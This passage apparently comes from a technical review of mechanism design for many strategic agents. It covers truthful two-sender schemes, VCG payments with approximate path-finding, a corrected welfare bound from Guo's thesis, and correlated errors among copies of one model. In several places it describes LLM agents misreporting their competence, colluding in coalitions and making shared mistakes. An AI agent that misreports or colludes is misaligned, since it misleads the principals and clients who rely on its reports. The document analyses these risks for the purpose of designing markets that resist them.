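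A single sender who knew $\omega$ and wanted the project accepted would report whatever led to acceptance. With two senders who each know only part of $\omega$, the receiver can remove the incentive to lie. In the paper's example, $r = 0$, $b = 3$, and each sender contributes −1, 0 or 1 to $\omega$ with equal probability. The receiver rejects if the reported total is negative, accepts if it is 0, and accepts with probability 1/3 if it is 1 or 2. A sender that adds 1 to its report gains 2 if the true total is −1, because the project is then accepted. It loses 2 if the true total is 0, because the probability of acceptance falls from 1 to 1/3. These two cases are equally likely, so the lie gains nothing on average. The receiver's expected payoff is 4/27, or about 0.15. It would be 0 with a single sender and about 0.44 if the receiver knew $\omega$.

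Best and colleagues show that the best mechanism becomes simple as $N$ grows. The receiver accepts if the reported total lies between two limits, $L$ and $U$, and rejects suspiciously good totals as well as bad ones. A slight exaggeration can turn a rejection into an acceptance at $L$, or an acceptance into a rejection at $U$. If $\omega$ has a standard normal distribution with density $\varphi$, their condition for honesty becomes

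$$(L + b)\,\varphi(L) = (U + b)\,\varphi(U).$$

With $r = 0$ and $b = 1$, the receiver does best with $L \approx -0.51$ and $U \approx 1.97$. Its expected payoff is then 0.292, compared with 0.242 if it accepted whenever the senders wanted and 0.399 if it knew $\omega$. It has to reject a project that everyone would like to accept about 2.5% of the time.

Adding senders does not remove the shortfall, because the senders and the receiver still disagree about 34% of the time. If each new sender brought new information instead, the spread of $\omega$ would grow and disagreements would become rare, occurring about 4% of the time with 100 senders.

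This example also shows why a small gain from lying can be unsafe to ignore. Suppose 10,000 senders face a receiver who accepts whenever the reported total is positive. A sender that adds 1 to its signal raises the total by 0.01 and gains about 0.004 on average. A designer might treat the mechanism as approximately truthful because this gain is so small. But if all the senders add 1, the total rises by 100, while the true total is rarely above 3.

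Payments help if agents see related things, as when several agents label the same image. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal that starts without knowing how agents' observations are related and learns this over $T$ rounds. The principal overpays $N$ agents by a total of order $N\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no adaptive mechanism can do better in the worst case. The overpayment per report is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so it falls with more rounds but not with more agents. The agents care only about the current round, and honesty is best for each only if the others are honest. As with other payments for matching reports, a large enough group may gain by agreeing on its answers.

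### More coalitions and more computation

Ten agents can form 1,013 coalitions of two or more, and a hundred can form about $10^{30}$. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of colluding, the chance that at least one pair does so is about 4% with ten agents and 99% with a hundred. In the seller market, one pair among a hundred can move the price by only about 0.02. But in an auction for a single contract, one pair may be enough to set the price, so more bidders do not always make collusion less harmful.

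Exact VCG can also become too slow to run. The mechanism has to find the best outcome for all the agents. To calculate the payments, it usually has to repeat the search with each agent left out in turn. This is easy in the seller market, because sorting the reports once gives both the winners and the price. It is much harder when the agents' outcomes constrain one another.

*Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents, such as delivery drones, that need collision-free routes. Each agent privately knows its value for arriving and its cost of delay. Finding the best set of routes is NP-hard, and the running time of the leading exact algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of agents. With 500 drones, VCG would need up to 501 runs of that algorithm, though these could run in parallel.

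Using a faster approximate algorithm usually breaks VCG's guarantee. Suppose an algorithm checks outcome X before outcome Y and accepts the first outcome with at least 90% of the highest possible total value.

| Outcome | Agent's value | Others' value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Y | 12 | 8 | 20 |

If the agent is honest, the algorithm stops at X, because X's total of 19 is more than 90% of the highest total, 20. If the agent claims that Y is worth 14 to it, the highest total becomes 22, X's total is less than 90% of that, and the algorithm chooses Y. VCG payments make the agent's utility equal to the true total minus a constant, so the lie raises its utility by 1.

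Friedrich and colleagues restore truthfulness by fixing a list of outcomes that reports cannot change and choosing the best one on the list. An agent can then change only which outcome is chosen, and lying leaves it no better off after payments. One of their mechanisms draws 100 random priority orders and plans routes in each order, with lower-priority agents avoiding the routes of higher-priority ones. It then picks the order with the highest reported value and calculates payments from the same list, without planning new routes. For 500 drones this takes 50,000 single-route searches, and the total grows in proportion to the number of agents.

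In tests with up to hundreds of agents, this mechanism handled problems that the exact mechanism could not finish within the time limit. It also produced more value than using one random order. However, it misses better outcomes that are not on the list, and it protects only against agents who lie alone.

### The thesis's welfare theorem

Guo makes a more optimistic claim about markets with many agents. Theorem 5.18 of the thesis concerns $n$ agents and $m$ tasks, each worth at most $V_{\max}$. An agent may misreport its competence, with probability $\varepsilon$, or secretly do a cheaper computation than the client ordered. A cryptographic check misses such a substitution with probability $e^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the check. The theorem states that if the market uses both an obviously strategy-proof mechanism and these checks, the expected loss of value is at most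 of order

$$(\varepsilon + e^{-\kappa})\,V_{\max}.$$

But the proof arrives at

$$(n\varepsilon + m e^{-\kappa})\,V_{\max}$$

and then drops $n$ and $m$, which is legitimate only if both are fixed. With $\kappa = 128$ the second term is negligible, so the dropped $n$ is what matters. Treating GPT-4's violation rate of 0.157 in games as a rate of misreporting gives the following figures.

| Agents | Stated bound | Bound in the proof | Chance that at least one misreports, if independent |
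|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.157\,V_{\max}$ | $1.57\,V_{\max}$ | 82% |
| 100 | $0.157\,V_{\max}$ | $15.7\,V_{\max}$ | Almost 100% |

Restoring the missing factor removes most of the claimed advantage. Guo says that the loss without a mechanism is at least of order $n\varepsilon V_{\max}$, and that combining a mechanism with the checks is exponentially better. But the proof gives the same order with a mechanism. The checks enormously reduce losses from computations that use few resources. The mechanism helps only if it lowers $\varepsilon$, and the theorem uses the same $\varepsilon$ with and without it. A numerical illustration in the thesis puts the combined loss for GPT-4 below $10^{-36}\,V_{\max}$, but it omits the misreporting term.

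The stated bound would make sense as a loss per task. If there are as many tasks as agents and each misreport spoils at most one task, the average loss per task is at most $(\varepsilon + e^{-\kappa})V_{\max}$, however many agents there are. A client with 100 tasks would still expect to lose up to 15.7 of them.

### When errors add up and when they cancel

In Guo's market, each misreport can spoil a different task, so the losses add up. The bound on Nash stability, $1 - n\varepsilon - \eta$, also weakens as $n$ grows, because a single agent's mistake can make a partition unstable. A mechanism that uses an average or a market price can do better, because errors that are too high partly offset errors that are too low.

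Suppose each report has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average of zero, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The standard deviation of the average error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the average becomes more accurate as $n$ grows. With $\sigma = 0.1$, its error is about 0.03 for 10 agents and 0.01 for 100. If $\rho = 0.25$, its error is about 0.057 for 10 agents and 0.051 for 100, and it never falls below 0.05. A hundred such agents are about as informative as four independent ones. If every agent also exaggerates by 0.1, the average is too high by 0.1, no matter how many agents there are.

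Copies of one model share their training and often their instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and an update can change all their reports on the same day. If 100 agents each misreport with probability 0.157, the expected number of misreports is 15.7 whether or not their errors are correlated, but correlation makes it much more common for a large share of them to misreport at once.

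| | Independent agents | Copies that always act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that misreport | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Chance that nobody misreports | Almost 0 | 84.3% |
| Chance that more than half misreport | Almost 0 | 15.7% |

Guo's proof assumes that failures of the mechanism and the cryptographic checks are independent, but this assumption is unnecessary, as it was for the bound on the violation rate. Dependence among the agents matters more in practice. In Guo's compliance example, one model plays the institution, the regulators and the auditors using different prompts, so it could make the same mistake in all three roles.

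In the seller market, a shared error can have the same effect as a coalition. If sellers make independent errors, overstating or understating their costs by similar amounts, the price stays close to 0.50. If they all run on one model that overestimates costs by 0.1, the price rises to 0.60, whether there are 100 sellers or 10,000.
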